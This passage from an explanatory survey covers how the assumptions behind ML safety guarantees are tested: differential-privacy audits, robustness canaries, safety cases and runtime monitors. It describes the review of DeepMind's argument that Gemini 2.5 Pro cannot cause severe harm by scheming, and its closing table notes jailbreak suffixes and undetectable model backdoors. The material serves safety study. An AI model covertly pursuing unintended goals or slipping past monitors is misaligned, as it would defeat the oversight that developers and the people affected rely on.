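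In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch. Common implementations divide each noisy update by the batch size or its expected value, a step that the usual proof leaves out, so the amount of noise depends slightly on the number of records. Going from 101 records to 100 makes the noise about 1% larger. That change is too small to detect in a single number but easy to detect in an update containing a million numbers. In audits focused on small data sets, all four implementations they tested leaked more than the guarantee allowed. Earlier audits had mostly tested the version in the proof, so they could not have found this.

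### What a passed privacy audit leaves open

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show how much an audit's result can improve without any change in the proven guarantee. They added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious records during training, such as the mislabeled ones that auditors plant. Under a wide range of published attacks, the filter cut the measured privacy loss to about zero, with little drop in accuracy. It also reduced the measured loss under attacks they designed to get past it. They conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the theory can show, or auditors need better attacks.

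Attacks on finished models also take a lot of computation and don't locate the fault. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, instead inspect a program while it runs. They run it on one data set and save its noisy results, then run it on a data set that differs in one record, replacing the new noisy results with the saved ones. Everything the program calculates from those results should be the same in both runs. If anything differs, private data has bypassed the noise.

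They also check the program's declared limits. If a program declares that one person can change a total by at most 1, but the total differs by 5 between the two runs, the program adds too little noise. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. This method can still miss an error that appears only with untested data.

Auditors can also save computation by planting many records in a single training run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that for some algorithms, the lower limit on privacy loss from such an audit seems to stay below the true value.

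### Canaries for robustness

In privacy research, a canary is a record planted for an audit. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) applies the idea to adversarial examples. The auditor picks training images that a reference model seems likely to get wrong after a small change. The auditor leaves each image as it is but replaces its label with the model's second choice, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "dog". After training a new model on this data, the auditor checks which false labels the model has learned and searches for small changes to those images that make it predict the true ones.

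Jung and Szyller planted 500 canaries among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They compared how often they could restore a canary's true label with how often an ordinary attack fooled the model on a normal test image.

| Defense | Certificate? | Normal images fooled | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry adversarial training | No | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | No | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | No | 38.7% | 64.3% |
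| Randomized smoothing | Yes | 8.3% | 26.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | Yes | 15.3% | 31.7% |

For a defense without a certificate, a restored label reveals a weakness that the average accuracy doesn't show. It doesn't refute the defender's claim, because a reported accuracy under attack already allows for some failures. A label restored inside the certified radius would contradict a certificate, but Jung and Szyller found no such case. The canaries did have much smaller certified radii than normal images, averaging 0.06 compared with 0.45 for randomized smoothing.

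Finding no false certificates is modest evidence that none exist. When Jung and Szyller tested CROWN-IBP, they rounded each certified radius down to a whole number of brightness levels before attacking, so they would almost certainly have missed rounding errors like those that Jin and colleagues exploited.

The table also makes the uncertified defenses look weaker than they are. Restoring a canary means pushing the model toward what the picture really shows, which should be easier than pushing it away. Jung and Szyller's control test supports this. They matched each adversarial-training canary with a normal training image of the same class and similar vulnerability, which kept its true label. The model still gave 24% of these images the reference model's second choice, and small changes restored the true label for 99% of those. The false labels therefore made the model give the wrong answer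 more often, for 67% of the canaries, but did not create the weakness.

The auditor must also control the training, and the audited model differs slightly from the one a company would deploy. With adversarial training, the canaries lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 81.2%. On ImageNet, the models learned only 2% to 15% of the false labels, which leaves fewer canaries to test. The method takes the norm ball as given, so it can't show whether a real attacker would stay inside it.

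### Safety cases

Many assumptions about attackers and the world have no formula that an auditor could test. In other safety-critical industries, engineers record such assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones and link each to its evidence. They can also state the conditions and assumptions the argument depends on, as *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* explains.

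Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For the warehouse robot, one claim would be that people move no faster than 2 meters per second, and the evidence might be a month of measurements. A defeater would be that the month did not include a fire drill. The engineers could measure a drill, make the robots stop when the alarm sounds, or list the defeater as unresolved where the person approving the robots will see it.

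Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). One premise was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. That premise rested on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument.

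The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is enough to put the premise in doubt. Because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

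The safety case also did not specify which tools and safeguards surrounded the model, which employees would use it, or what observation would invalidate the argument. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of this information may exist but be unpublished. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The method requires a list of deliberate simplifications, with a reason why each is "true enough" for the decision. They found that this work led them to change the system as well as the argument. But they did the exercise only on paper, and they did not try out the tests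 they had designed to check whether a decision-maker understands the safety case.

### Checking the world model while the system runs

A safety case can become invalid after deployment. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that engineers approved for certain visibility and sensor conditions. The car has to keep checking that those conditions hold. Zou notes that current world models are good at predicting what will happen next but often don't represent the limits within which the safety argument applies.

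Dalrymple and colleagues want to compare an AI's world model with events as they happen, and engineers have developed ways to do this for simpler systems. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how to derive a monitor from a verified model of a machine and its surroundings. The monitor checks whether each measurement and control decision agrees with the model, and a fallback controller takes over if one doesn't.

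Some assumptions can't be observed directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each one holds and combine the estimates. If safety requires two independent assumptions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined probability is 0.72. In tests on an underwater vehicle and on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley, the combined monitors predicted safety failures better than monitors for single assumptions. The method needs a model that accounts for most safe behavior, and it works only if a broken assumption usually leads to failure.

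Monitors also raise false alarms. In simulations from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the monitor sometimes activated the fallback when nothing would have gone wrong, and the system had no way to return to normal operation.

A correct alarm can still come too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each assumption, the signal to watch, the threshold for an alarm, the response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 meters per second, and its monitor needs half a second to recognize someone running toward it at 4 meters per second. The gap shrinks by 3 meters before the robot brakes and by 5 more while it stops, so the monitor must start detecting the runner from at least 8 meters away.

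A dirty camera could hide the runner from both the monitor and the fallback. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure like this can disable several safeguards at once, and recommends testing the safeguards together as well as separately. Updates to the world model are another difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) found little direct evidence that a system can automatically renew its safety guarantee as the model keeps changing. None of these experiments involved a world model as broad as Guaranteed Safe AI would need.

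### Which assumptions have a test?

The table lists published tests, followed by assumptions for which no general test exists.

| Assumption | Published test | What a pass leaves open, or why there is no test |
|---|---|---|
| Training code adds enough noise to protect privacy | One planted record, by Tramèr and colleagues | Other records and stronger attacks |
| Training selects data as the privacy proof assumes | Measured against claimed privacy loss, by Annamalai and colleagues | Gaps that large batches or a weak attacker conceal |
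| A privacy library has no leak around its noise | Replayed runs, by Cebere and colleagues | Data sets that nobody tried |
| No change within the certified radius alters the label | Canaries, by Jung and Szyller | Untried inputs and tiny rounding errors |
| Smoothing noise has the right distribution | Bell-curve test, by Dahiya and colleagues | Subtler tampering, or tampering after the test |
| A verifier never declares a false property proved | Planted counterexamples, in *SoundnessBench* | Bugs that the planted cases don't trigger |
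| A jailbreak depends on a fragile or removable suffix | Plain-language prompts, by Pratap and colleagues | Untried prompts and attackers who adapt |
| Severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Search for past counterexamples, in the external review | Harm without a precedent |
| The conditions behind a safety proof still hold | Run-time monitors, by Ruchkin and colleagues | Changes that are too fast or that no sensor detects |
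| Future attackers will stay within the threat model | None | Records cover only past attacks |
| The world model includes every relevant effect | None | Nobody can list the effects they have overlooked |
| The specification rules out everything unacceptable | None | No complete list of unacceptable outcomes exists to compare it with |
| A model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor | None that is both general and efficient | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
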